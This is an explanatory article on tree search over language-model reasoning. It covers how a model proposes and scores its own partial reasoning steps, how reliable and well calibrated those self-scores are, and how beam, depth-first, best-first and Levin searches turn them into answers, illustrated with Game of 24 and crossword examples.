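# Tree search over language model reasoning with the model's own evaluations as the value function

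## What has to be added to a language model before it can search its own reasoning?

Tree search over language model reasoning is a way to use a large language model on problems that take several steps. An ordinary computer program prompts the model for a few possible next steps, prompts it again to rate how promising each one is, and continues from those with the highest ratings. The best-known version comes from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Most parts of the method are much older than language models, but using the same model to write and score the steps is unusual.

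### What a language model does on its own

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software cuts a text before the model processes it. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, so "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are its conditional distribution, "conditional" because they depend on the text so far. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1 (a real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens). The probability of a longer text $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

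$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Generating text requires a rule for picking a token from the distribution. The software then appends that token and runs the model again. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so it always chooses "mat". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it chooses "roof" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 0.5$, the three probabilities above become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At $T = 2$, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A search that samples its alternatives needs some randomness, since greedy decoding from one prompt gives the same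 text every time. Yao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7.

The probabilities come from training, usually in two stages. In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of mostly human-written text. The model therefore learns to predict mistakes that people often write as well as truths. Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences. People rate or compare answers, and the training makes answers like the ones they preferred more probable. The model still produces a conditional distribution over next tokens, but that distribution now also reflects what raters approved of. GPT-4, the main model in the Tree of Thoughts experiments, had been through both stages.

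How much such a model can work out depends a good deal on what it writes before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt's worked example contained only a question and an answer, the model replied 27. When the example also spelled out the intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, the model correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models tested. The gain disappeared when models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, so extra computation alone does not explain it. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can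 be enough, without any worked examples.

The steps help because they become part of the text on which the model conditions. A wrong step becomes part of that text too. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had ended in a wrong answer and found 46% of them almost correct, spoiled by something like a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. Yao and colleagues saw a harsher version in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chains were beyond rescue after the first step. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, a chain that opens with 4 + 9 has already lost, and ordinary decoding never takes a token back. (Later models, trained to reason at length, often notice a mistake and correct it further down the page, though still in one continuous stream of text.)

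### The loop around the model

A search needs earlier points it can return to, so the first decision is how much text counts as one step of reasoning, called a thought. Yao and colleagues used a word or two in a crossword, one line of arithmetic in the Game of 24, and a short plan in a writing task. They advised making thoughts small enough that the model can produce varied and sensible ones, and large enough that it can judge where they lead. A single token is usually too small to judge. A state, $s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$, consists of the problem $x$ and the thoughts $z_1, \dots, z_i$ written so far on one branch.

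The rest is a loop. For the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13 it runs as follows.

1. The search program, which is ordinary code, sends the current state to the model with a prompt asking for possible next steps. In this role the model is the proposer. It might write "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)" and "4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10, 13, 13)", among others.
2. The search program sends each resulting state back to the model under a different prompt, which asks whether the numbers left over can still reach 24. Now the model is the evaluator. It answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program asks three times for each thought and converts the answers into a number, the self-score. (Other ways of getting a self-score exist, including votes and the model's own token probabilities.)
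3. The search program compares the self-scores, keeps the five best states and drops the others.
4. It repeats the cycle from the states it kept. The branch that began with 13 − 9 = 4 can go on to 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24.

Other search programs select differently, and some return to a branch they had set aside, but they all need something to rank states by.

The same network proposes thoughts and evaluates them. A new thought is a draw $z \sim p_\theta^{\text{propose}}(z \mid s)$ and a score is a draw $v \sim p_\theta^{\text{value}}(v \mid s)$, where the superscripts stand for two prompts and $\theta$ is the same in both. Because no separately trained model checks the network's work, a gap in what the weights encode can affect both how it writes a step and how it judges that step.

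The tree exists only in the search program. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes the language model as a stateless component that keeps nothing between calls, so each prompt has to contain all the information the model needs about the branch. The program records the branches, picks the one to extend and stops the search. Sharon calls this program the "search agent". Here "agent" distinguishes the program's role from the model's, and leaves open whether the combined system has goals in any richer sense.

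A program of this kind also has a different environment from a robot or a game player. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment is just the growing text. Adding a thought to a state gives one new state, the old text plus the new thought, and nothing outside the program responds. A designer can change that by adding an external check, meaning any signal of success from outside the model, such as a calculator, a unit test for computer code, a simulator or a human rating, but the loop can run without one.

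### Where the scores used to come from

This way of solving problems goes back to the 1950s. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic by generating possibilities and evaluating partial solutions. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They estimated that trying every possibility would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes by using heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying.

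Newell and Simon (1975) wrote in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that to state a problem is to give a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but it comes at the end of a game. A player choosing a move mid-game can only rely on what Newell and Simon called "approximate, and often erroneous, measures" of whether a line of play is heading for a win.

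Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from feedback on its actions, has a name for each side of this. The reward is the feedback itself. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, shows the two clearly. In the account of Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the reward was zero after every move until the game ended, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, as the rules determined. The value of a position $s$ was the final result $z$ to expect if both sides chose their remaining moves by some fixed policy $p$:

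$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s, \text{ both sides play by } p]$$

If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns −1, a position from which the player to move wins nine games in ten and loses the other has a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This value is a forecast of the reward at the end of the game. A search program uses it because playing every line out to the end would take far too long.

People used to write such functions by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, belonged to a family of programs that judged positions by features grandmasters had devised, with carefully tuned weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Typical features are material and king safety. AlphaGo learned its value function instead. Its designers had the program play against itself,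 took 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained a network to predict the winner. That network and a second one that suggested moves guided the program's search when it beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

Because the rules of Go settle who won, the designers could also measure how far off the forecasts were. Their first value network, trained on complete games from an online Go server, had a mean squared error of 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on other games, so they concluded that it had memorized results. When they trained the network on the self-play positions and the actual results of those games instead, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

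### The model as its own judge

In May 2023, several researchers applied tree search to language models, but they disagreed about what should evaluate the reasoning. Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, built a solver for small Sudoku puzzles in which the model only proposed how to fill in more cells. Hand-written code checked each partly filled board against the rules of Sudoku, and sent the search back a step when a board broke them or when more than five continuations had failed. So although the system's name is nearly identical to Tree of Thoughts, its model did not evaluate its own reasoning. The system also had no value function, because the code could detect a broken rule but could not estimate whether a board that broke none could still be completed. Long suspected that this was why the solver ran out of time on one of the ten 4×4 puzzles, and suggested using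 neural networks as checkers for tasks where rules are hard to write down.

Yao and colleagues filled the same gap with the language model itself. They wrote that search heuristics had so far been either programmed, as in Deep Blue, or learned, as in AlphaGo. They proposed instead that the model reason in words about how promising a state is, which they expected to be more flexible than fixed rules and to need less data than a specially trained network. A survey of such methods, *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024), treats this as the main difference from Long's design. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), from the same month, also used the model to predict the results of moves. In a block-stacking puzzle, the model described how the blocks would stand after each move, without using real or simulated blocks.

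It is disputable whether the third option is separate from the second. Sharon classes a model's ratings of partial solutions as learned evaluation, because they too are fitted to data rather than computed from the problem. That seems right, but it weakens the comparison with AlphaGo. AlphaGo's value network learned from the results of games, while GPT-4 learned from text and people's ratings of answers, and nobody tuned its "sure" and "impossible" ratings to match success at the Game of 24. The search doesn't tune them either, because a self-score guides the work on one problem without changing the model's weights, as a reward in training would.

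In the Game of 24, the model's scores can be right or wrong, because the remaining numbers either can make 24 or cannot. Yao and colleagues used arithmetic to grade the final answers, but the model's own scores alone chose the branches. Their creative writing task, which asked for four coherent paragraphs ending in four given sentences, had no such fact to check the model's judgements against. The model drafted five plans and voted five times on which was best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. The researchers later compared the finished passages using GPT-4's ratings and their own blind judgements, but neither was used in the search. The votes worked like a value function in that they decided which branch survived. However, a value function is by definition a forecast of reward, and this task had no final reward to forecast.

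## How does a model score its own unfinished reasoning?

A search program can get a self-score by asking the model a question about a state or by looking at the probabilities the model computed while writing that state. Both scores are functions of the model's conditional distribution, but they use different parts of it, so they mean different things.

### Asking the model

To turn replies such as "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" into a number, the designer gives each possible reply $c$ a weight $w(c)$. The average over many replies then approaches

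$$V(s) = \sum_c w(c)\, p_\theta^{\text{value}}(c \mid s)$$

Sharon gives the example of weighting "sure" as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0. Suppose the model rates one state "sure" half the time and "impossible" the other half, and always rates another state "maybe". Both states score 1 with these weights, but if "sure" counted for 3, the first would score 1.5. The designer sets the weights by hand, and they determine how much the search favors states with mixed ratings like the first.

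A rating from 1 to 10 uses the same formula with $w(c) = c$. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each finished passage five times this way, the standard deviation of a passage's ratings averaged about 0.56, so the ratings were fairly stable. The meaning of a 7 is less clear. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by tying words to probabilities. The model places its earlier answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Anyone can then check the labels by seeing, for example, whether 60% to 70% of the answers marked "Likely" (0.6–0.7) are right.

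The program can also skip the sampling and read the probability of a single token. If $q$ is a yes-or-no question about the latest step, the score is

$$V(s) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid s, q)$$

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* asks the model "Is this reasoning step correct?", while *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) asks "Is this reasoning step useful?" The answers can differ. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, but the remaining numbers can't make 24. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) used a multiple-choice version and took the probability of option A as the score. A probability gives a finer score than one sampled word, but it requires access to token probabilities, which GPT-4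 did not provide at the time.

In a vote, the model sees a whole set of states $S$ in one prompt and names the best:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{1}[s = s^*], \qquad s^* \sim p_\theta^{\text{vote}}(s^* \mid S)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The share of the votes that a state wins estimates its probability of being named, which depends on the states it is compared with. A writing plan that gets four votes out of five against weak rivals might get none against strong ones. As Sharon points out, a vote therefore only orders the states the model compared, and the program cannot use it to rank states from different parents. Verdicts, ratings and yes-probabilities put every state on a common scale, at least nominally, so a program can use them to compare branches from anywhere in the tree.

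### Reading the probabilities of the text

The model has already assigned a probability to every thought it wrote, and the program can use the likelihood of the whole branch as its score:

$$V(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{i} p_\theta(z_j \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{j-1})$$

Scoring a thought by its likelihood needs no extra calls to the model, which is why *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses it to guide search on a tight budget. The program has to sample each thought separately. If the model lists five options in one reply, the probability of the fifth depends on the four before it, so the scores are not independent. Each added thought also tends to lower a branch's score. Two thoughts with probability 0.5 each give a branch a score of 0.25, and a third with the same probability lowers it to 0.125, even if it is an excellent step. Likelihoods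 can be compared directly between branches of similar length, but otherwise the program needs a correction, such as averaging over tokens.

Agreement is another score that requires no question about quality. The program samples $m$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ from the same state and takes the share of the most common one:

$$V(s) = \max_a \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a], \qquad a_k \sim p_\theta(a \mid s)$$

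If eight of ten samples give the answer 6, the score is 0.8. With more samples, the score approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer. These scores also share a common scale, from 0 to 1. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* uses this score for answers to subquestions in math problems. Numerical answers are easy to count, but for answers in ordinary language, *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* first merges those that mean similar things. Counting usually doesn't work for paragraphs of fiction, because hardly any two samples will match.

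### Is probable text successful text?

Scoring a branch by its likelihood assumes that the more probable a line of reasoning is as text, the more likely it is to reach a solution. Sharon writes this as $p(\text{success} \mid s) \approx p(s)$. The assumption can fail. In the Game of 24, most of GPT-4's chains could no longer reach a solution after one step, so the model was assigning much of its probability to first steps that could not succeed.

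The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question, but a model gives them different probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave this as a reason for showing a model the possible answers before asking it to choose. Scoring by agreement avoids the problem by adding up the different ways of reaching an answer, but it still relies on the most frequent answer being right.

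In a separately prompted judgement, the program gives the model the state and a question about it, then measures the probability of "Yes". This differs from the probability of the state itself, so a step that the model would rarely write can still score highly. The method therefore doesn't rely on probable text being successful, though it does assume that the model's answers about success track actual success.

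Xie and colleagues compared likelihood with prompted judgement on reasoning written by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. The scores of right and wrong solutions differed clearly for arithmetic problems but were nearly the same for commonsense questions. For both kinds of problem, the prompted judgement separated right from wrong better than likelihood did. Their search scored each step as $p^{\lambda} C^{1-\lambda}$, where $p$ is the likelihood, $C$ is the judgement and $\lambda$ was 0.5. It solved 80.2% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 74.5% using one score alone and 77.1% using the other, so each seems to carry information that the other lacks.

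The prompted judgements also had weaknesses. The model gave high scores to a tidy argument that Freya is not a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, because she is Norse and they are Greek, although the dataset's answer was that she is. It gave low scores to a correct solution to a problem about yarn, apparently because the variables were poorly named.

More recent measurements suggest that how well likelihood predicts correctness depends heavily on the model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests perplexity, a per-token measure of how improbable a model found its own answer. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity reached 0.793 for Qwen-7B, but 0.504 for OLMo-7B and 0.483 for Mistral-7B. Entropy, which measures how widely a model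 spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, reached 0.774 for OLMo-7B and 0.851 for Mistral-7B. These two models' distributions therefore contained information about correctness that the likelihood of the chosen tokens did not capture. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that a model's confidence in a step cannot verify that the step follows from its premises.

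### Forecasts and verdicts

In a puzzle like the Game of 24, the model's score for a partial solution is a prediction of whether it can still reach 24, and that prediction is right or wrong even if no one checks it.

The model's score for a state could estimate either whether any solution can be reached from it or how likely this particular system is to find one. These differ when a state is solvable only by a step that the proposer never suggests. The second estimate is closer to AlphaGo's value function, which assumes a fixed policy for the remaining moves. The Game of 24 prompt elicits the first, although the second would be more useful to a program deciding where to use its next calls.

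A forecast can be wrong without anyone noticing during the search. In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiments, the evaluator sometimes rated a word "impossible" when the puzzle was solved. For example, GPT-4 treated "agend", a valid but obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

When the model votes on plans for a piece of creative writing, no reference like a dictionary can settle whether its choice is correct. The prompt calls for the plan most promising for the instruction but does not specify which readers should find it promising. The self-score is a judgment that may be sensible, and people may agree with it, but nothing in the program makes it true or false. Sharon observes that when a search discards a branch on such a task, the branch has only ranked lower than others and is not invalid.

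A designer could turn the verdict into a forecast by choosing a standard, for example that most of a named panel of readers would prefer the resulting passage. The votes could then be mistaken. The standard would have to come from the designer because the loop of proposing and voting doesn't contain one. The form of a score doesn't show whether it is a forecast or a verdict, since a 7 out of 10 can be a forecast about a puzzle or a verdict on a poem.

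### Estimates without guarantees

Classical search has a stricter standard for forecasts. A heuristic usually estimates the remaining cost of reaching a goal, and it is admissible if it never overestimates that cost. Straight-line distance is admissible for planning a drive because no road between two towns is shorter than the straight line. The search algorithm A* ranks states by the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost, and its guarantee of returning the lowest-cost route depends on the heuristic being admissible.

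Self-scores offer no such guarantee. Sharon reviewed twelve implementations from nine published works and found that none computed its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. Those that had a heuristic took it from something fitted to data, usually the language model itself, even when the program could check a finished answer exactly by evaluating an expression or running a simulator. Two further systems, ToolChain* and Q*, run A* over reasoning steps but also estimate the heuristic, so they lose A*'s guarantee.

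*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* comes closest to an exception. In its block-stacking puzzle, part of the score is based on how many of the goal's conditions the arrangement of the blocks meets. But the language model predicts that arrangement itself, so errors in the prediction lead to errors in the count.

The crossword error shows what goes missing. One standard way to convert a probability of success into a cost is to take $-\log V(s)$. A score of 0 for "impossible" then becomes an infinite cost, and if the state was solvable, that is as large an overestimate as there can be. A program that prunes on the strength of it may never return to the branch with the answer. (Yao and colleagues accepted this risk, writing that valuations need only be approximately helpful.)

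### Same weights, different answers

A model can propose a step and then reject it, even though the same weights do both jobs, because proposing and evaluating use different prompts and so different conditional distributions. Next-token training does not require the probability of "15" after "what is 7 + 8?" to match the probability of "True" after "7 + 8 = 15, True or False?" In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 to the first question and "False" to the second. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports this example and measures how common such disagreement was.

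For some tasks, Li and colleagues had the model write a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, and counted the pair as consistent when the model's later judgement matched what they had asked for. For others, the model had to pick out its own answer from two options in random order. Random guessing would score 50% on either test. They didn't simply ask the model whether its answer was correct, because a model that always said "correct" would have looked perfectly consistent.

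GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, and GPT-3.5 79.1%. GPT-4's consistency varied widely by task. It was 95.3% on trivia questions, 75.6% on addition and subtraction, and 62.0% on a task that asks the model to change one number in an equation so that the total is correct. The last task is the most like a search problem, and GPT-4's consistency on it was not far above chance.

A model can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make a mistake and then confirm it. But consistency and accuracy do seem to be related. When Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on only those of its outputs where its answers and judgements agreed, consistency rose from 60% to above 90%. Both its answers and its judgements became more accurate, without any human-labelled data. *RankAlign* (2025) later argued that yes-or-no agreement on a model's own answers is too narrow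 a test, and that the model should rank the whole set of candidates the same way when generating as when judging. This is closer to what a tree search needs, since its evaluator mostly chooses among alternatives.

### Calibration

Whether a self-score has the right order and whether it has the right size are separate questions. A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if states with a score of $v$ succeed a fraction $v$ of the time:

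$$P(\text{success} \mid V(s) = v) = v$$

A model that scores every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8 ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. A program that keeps the five best states needs only the ranking, while one that drops every state below 0.5 needs calibrated scores. Calibration applies only to forecasts, so it doesn't apply to a vote on writing plans, which has no success rate to match.

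Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic carried out an early large study of this in 2022. Their models, with up to 52 billion parameters, answered questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, among other tasks. The researchers then asked each model whether one of its own answers was true, and called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Adding twenty examples made calibration reasonably good but did less to help the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

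Some of their other results bear on tree search:

- Models of every size found it easier to judge the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that it is overconfident about them. An evaluator in a tree search is always judging the model's own samples.
- Showing the model several of its other samples first improved its judgement of short answers, but helped less with long ones such as programs. A search program has such samples to hand, in the form of sibling branches.
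- Models were well calibrated when choosing among visible options, and much less so when "none of the above" replaced one of them. Comparing concrete options seems to be easier than judging each on its own, which is some support for using votes.
- Training on human preferences made the probabilities look badly miscalibrated, though a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired this on three tests. For a yes-or-no score, changing the temperature alters the numbers but not their order, so a search that only ranks branches would make the same choices.

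### Is judging easier than writing?

In the 2022 study, answers that the model rated above 50% were right substantially more often than its answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Many people have since relied on the idea that models are better at judging answers than producing them, which is called the generation–verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three kinds of gap. A factual gap is like recognizing a name one could not recall. A computational gap arises when solutions are easier to check than to find, and an aesthetic gap is like recognizing good prose without being able to write it. They measured the factual gap, noting that aesthetic outputs are hard to measure objectively. This fits the distinction above, since a verdict has no accuracy to compare.

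Researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models could reliably recognize a fact before they could produce it, and they kept that ability longer during later training on other material. When the researchers changed the answer to a question, the models gave the new answer if asked but still accepted the old one as well. Two branches that contradict each other can therefore both pass when a model scores each one separately as yes or no.

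The same researchers also tested commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, on real records from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time. When shown a score to judge, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing is right half the time on the yes-or-no task and almost never when producing a score. A fairer test has the model separately judge one right and one wrong score, as in a search with two branches. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would approve only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining 28% or so, it would accept both or neither, so the search could not use its judgments to choose between them. More reasoning effort did not improve overall accuracy at judging, but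 it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong.

The reliability of a "yes" also depends on the share of branches that are good. At these rates, if half the branches are good, about 87% of those the model accepts will be good. If only one in ten is good, that figure falls to 43%. Good branches may well be that rare early in a hard problem.

Another reason not to apply these figures to tree search is that the candidates were complete answers, and the wrong ones came from the experimenters rather than the model. A search has to score unfinished reasoning. Checking that (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) equals 24 takes one line of arithmetic, but deciding whether 4, 4 and 10 can still reach 24 means looking for a way to do it. Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to try a few continuations before giving its judgment. This is easy when 5, 5 and 14 are left, because they add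 up to 24. When many steps remain, the evaluator has to do much of the proposer's work, so any advantage of judging reasoning over writing it is likely to shrink.

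## How do the search algorithms turn scores into one answer?

Two search programs can return different answers even when they get identical self-scores from the same model, because one may permanently discard a low-scoring state that the other returns to later.

### Keeping the best few states

For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used a loop they called breadth-first search. It works through the tree one level at a time, keeping only the $b$ highest-scoring new states at each level. After $T$ levels, the model writes the final answer from the state with the highest score. The designer chooses $b$ and $T$.

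The paper doesn't give the weights that turn verdicts into numbers. The code released with it counts "sure" as 20, "maybe" as 1 (the code's word is "likely") and "impossible" as 0.001, then adds up the three verdicts on each state. Suppose that for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the proposer offers three first steps and the evaluator gives these verdicts:

| First step | Numbers left | Verdicts | Self-score |
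|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 41 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1.002 |

Yao and colleagues kept five states, so they would have kept all three of these. With $b = 2$, the program drops 4 + 9, which is correct because the numbers left, 10, 13 and 13, cannot make 24.

In the second round, the proposer might continue the first branch with 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6) or 4 + 4 = 8 (left: 8, 10). It might continue the second with 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 6) or 6 + 9 = 15 (left: 13, 15). If the evaluator is right every time, each state with 4 and 6 left scores 60 and the other two score 0.003. The program keeps the two states that scored 60. In the third round, the proposer continues with 4 × 6 = 24, and the model writes out (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

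Both places on the list went to the same position in the second round because the two branches had done the same subtractions in a different order. The program treats them as different states, since a state is a piece of text and the texts differ. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates reliably as an open problem for tree search over language. It is easy when a program can read the remaining numbers, but much harder when two paragraphs make the same argument.

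With these weights, the program in effect ranks states by how many times the model output "sure" and uses the "maybes" to break ties. A state with one "sure" and two "impossibles" scores 20.002 and ranks above a state with three "maybes", which scores 3. With Sharon's example weights of 2, 1 and 0, the order would be reversed because the first state would score 2 and the second would still score 3.

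Most of the model calls are evaluations. If every proposal lists eight options, a three-level search with $b = 5$ makes 11 proposal calls (one at the first level and five at each of the next two) and produces 88 new states. At three verdicts per state, that is 264 evaluations.

Sharon points out that the classical name for this method is beam search, since a textbook breadth-first search keeps every state on a level. With a beam, the number of states grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. However, the program can't go back to a state it has dropped, even if none of the states it kept leads to a solution.

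### Following one branch until it fails

Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for their 5×5 crosswords, which have ten clues and so can take up to ten steps. The program follows one branch and keeps the alternatives in reserve.

1. Ask the proposer for next thoughts from the current state, and sort them from most to least promising.
2. Take the first thought on the list and ask the evaluator to score the state it leads to.
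3. If the score is above a threshold, move to that state and start again from step 1. If not, prune the state, along with everything that could follow from it, and try the next thought.
4. When the list runs out, backtrack to the previous state and carry on down its list.
5. Record an answer whenever a branch reaches its full length.

The crossword search uses two self-scores. The program prompts the proposer five times for words and its confidence in them, then combines the replies to decide which word to try first. It then has the evaluator check whether each remaining clue still has a possible answer, and prunes the board if the evaluator rates even one clue as impossible to fill. For example, if the first two rows are "tasks" and "motor", the first column has to start with "tm", so the evaluator should rate its clue, "To heap", as impossible.

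This search can backtrack from a bad choice of word, so it only loses time if the evaluator wrongly approves a board. It cannot recover from a wrong rating of "impossible", like the one for "agend".

Yao and colleagues stopped the search after 100 steps and returned the deepest board it had explored, or the first of these if several tied, so scores didn't directly determine the final answer. This rule favors boards with many words filled in, whether or not the words are right. The program solved 4 of the 20 puzzles, but would have solved 7 if it had returned the best board it had visited.

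### Combining probability with judgement

Xie and colleagues also used beam search, but their score multiplies together the results for all the steps so far:

$$E(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\lambda}\, C_t^{1-\lambda}$$

As before, $p_t$ is the likelihood of step $t$ and $C_t$ is the model's judgement of it. At $\lambda = 1$ the program ranks chains purely by likelihood, and at $\lambda = 0$ purely by the model's judgement.

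The program keeps $k$ chains. It samples $n$ next steps for each one, which gives $nk$ candidates, and has the model judge them all. It then draws $k$ candidates at random, without repeats, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(E/\tau)$, where $E$ is a candidate's score. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes the draw favor high scores more strongly. If two candidates score 0.6 and 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the program is about 2.7 times as likely to draw the higher-scoring one. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary beam search, which keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest scores.

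Some randomness is useful when the program will take the most common answer from several finished chains, because near-identical chains would add little to the vote. But errors from random choices can build up over a long chain, so Xie and colleagues lowered $\tau$ after each step. Lowering $\tau$ also helps because scores shrink as chains grow, which can narrow the gap between them. If the two chains above continue at the same quality for four steps, their scores shrink to about 0.13 and 0.06. At an unchanged $\tau$ of 0.1, the better chain is then only about twice as likely to survive.

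For math problems, the model wrote its steps as lines of Python, and an interpreter ran the finished program to get the answer. The interpreter does the arithmetic reliably but doesn't test whether the program is right for the problem, so a program that adds where it should subtract still runs and gives a number.

### Choosing from anywhere in the tree

A best-first search keeps every state it has generated but not yet extended, and always extends the most promising one, wherever it is in the tree. It can leave a branch that is going badly and return to it later. This requires comparing states at different depths, unlike a search that moves one level at a time.

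A* makes the comparison with the sum $f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$, the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost, and extends the state with the lowest total. A self-score $V$ has to become a cost before it can serve as $h$. Besides $-\log V$, Sharon gives the conversion $1/V - 1$, and the two can lead to opposite choices. Take one state after a single thought with a self-score of 0.2, and another after three thoughts with a self-score of 0.5, and count each thought as a cost of 1:

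| State | Cost with $1/V - 1$ | Cost with $-\log V$ |
|---|---|---|
| One thought, $V = 0.2$ | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 1.61 = 2.61 |
| Three thoughts, $V = 0.5$ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 0.69 = 3.69 |

The first conversion sends the program deeper into the second branch, and the other sends it back to the first.

A designer can avoid mixing units by measuring the path cost as $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the branch's likelihood. Then $f(s) = -\log\big(p(s)\,V(s)\big)$, and the program ranks states by likelihood times self-score. This is close to Xie and colleagues' formula with equal weights. According to Sharon, ToolChain* gets $h$ from stored plans and the model's estimate of how many steps remain, while Q* trains a separate model to estimate the value.

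Levin tree search does without an evaluator. Pendurkar and Sharon adapted it to language models, with the cost

$$\text{cost}(s) = \frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of thoughts so far and $\pi(s)$ is the probability of the whole path. Suppose the model gives probability 0.51 to a first thought A and 0.49 to a first thought B. After A it is torn between two continuations at 0.5 each, and after B it gives one continuation 0.9. The costs are 1.96 for A, 2.04 for B, 7.84 for each continuation of A and 4.54 for the likely continuation of B. The program therefore extends A, then B, and then the likely continuation of B. A depth-first search guided by the same probabilities would go into A's branch on the strength of a 2-point lead and might have to search everything there before trying B. Pendurkar and Sharon call this the initial-commitment problem.

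The program compares raw probabilities across the whole tree. If it rescaled the probabilities of the thoughts sampled from each state to add up to 1, three thoughts with probability 0.01 each would become 0.33 each, and a state with only improbable thoughts would look much better than it was.

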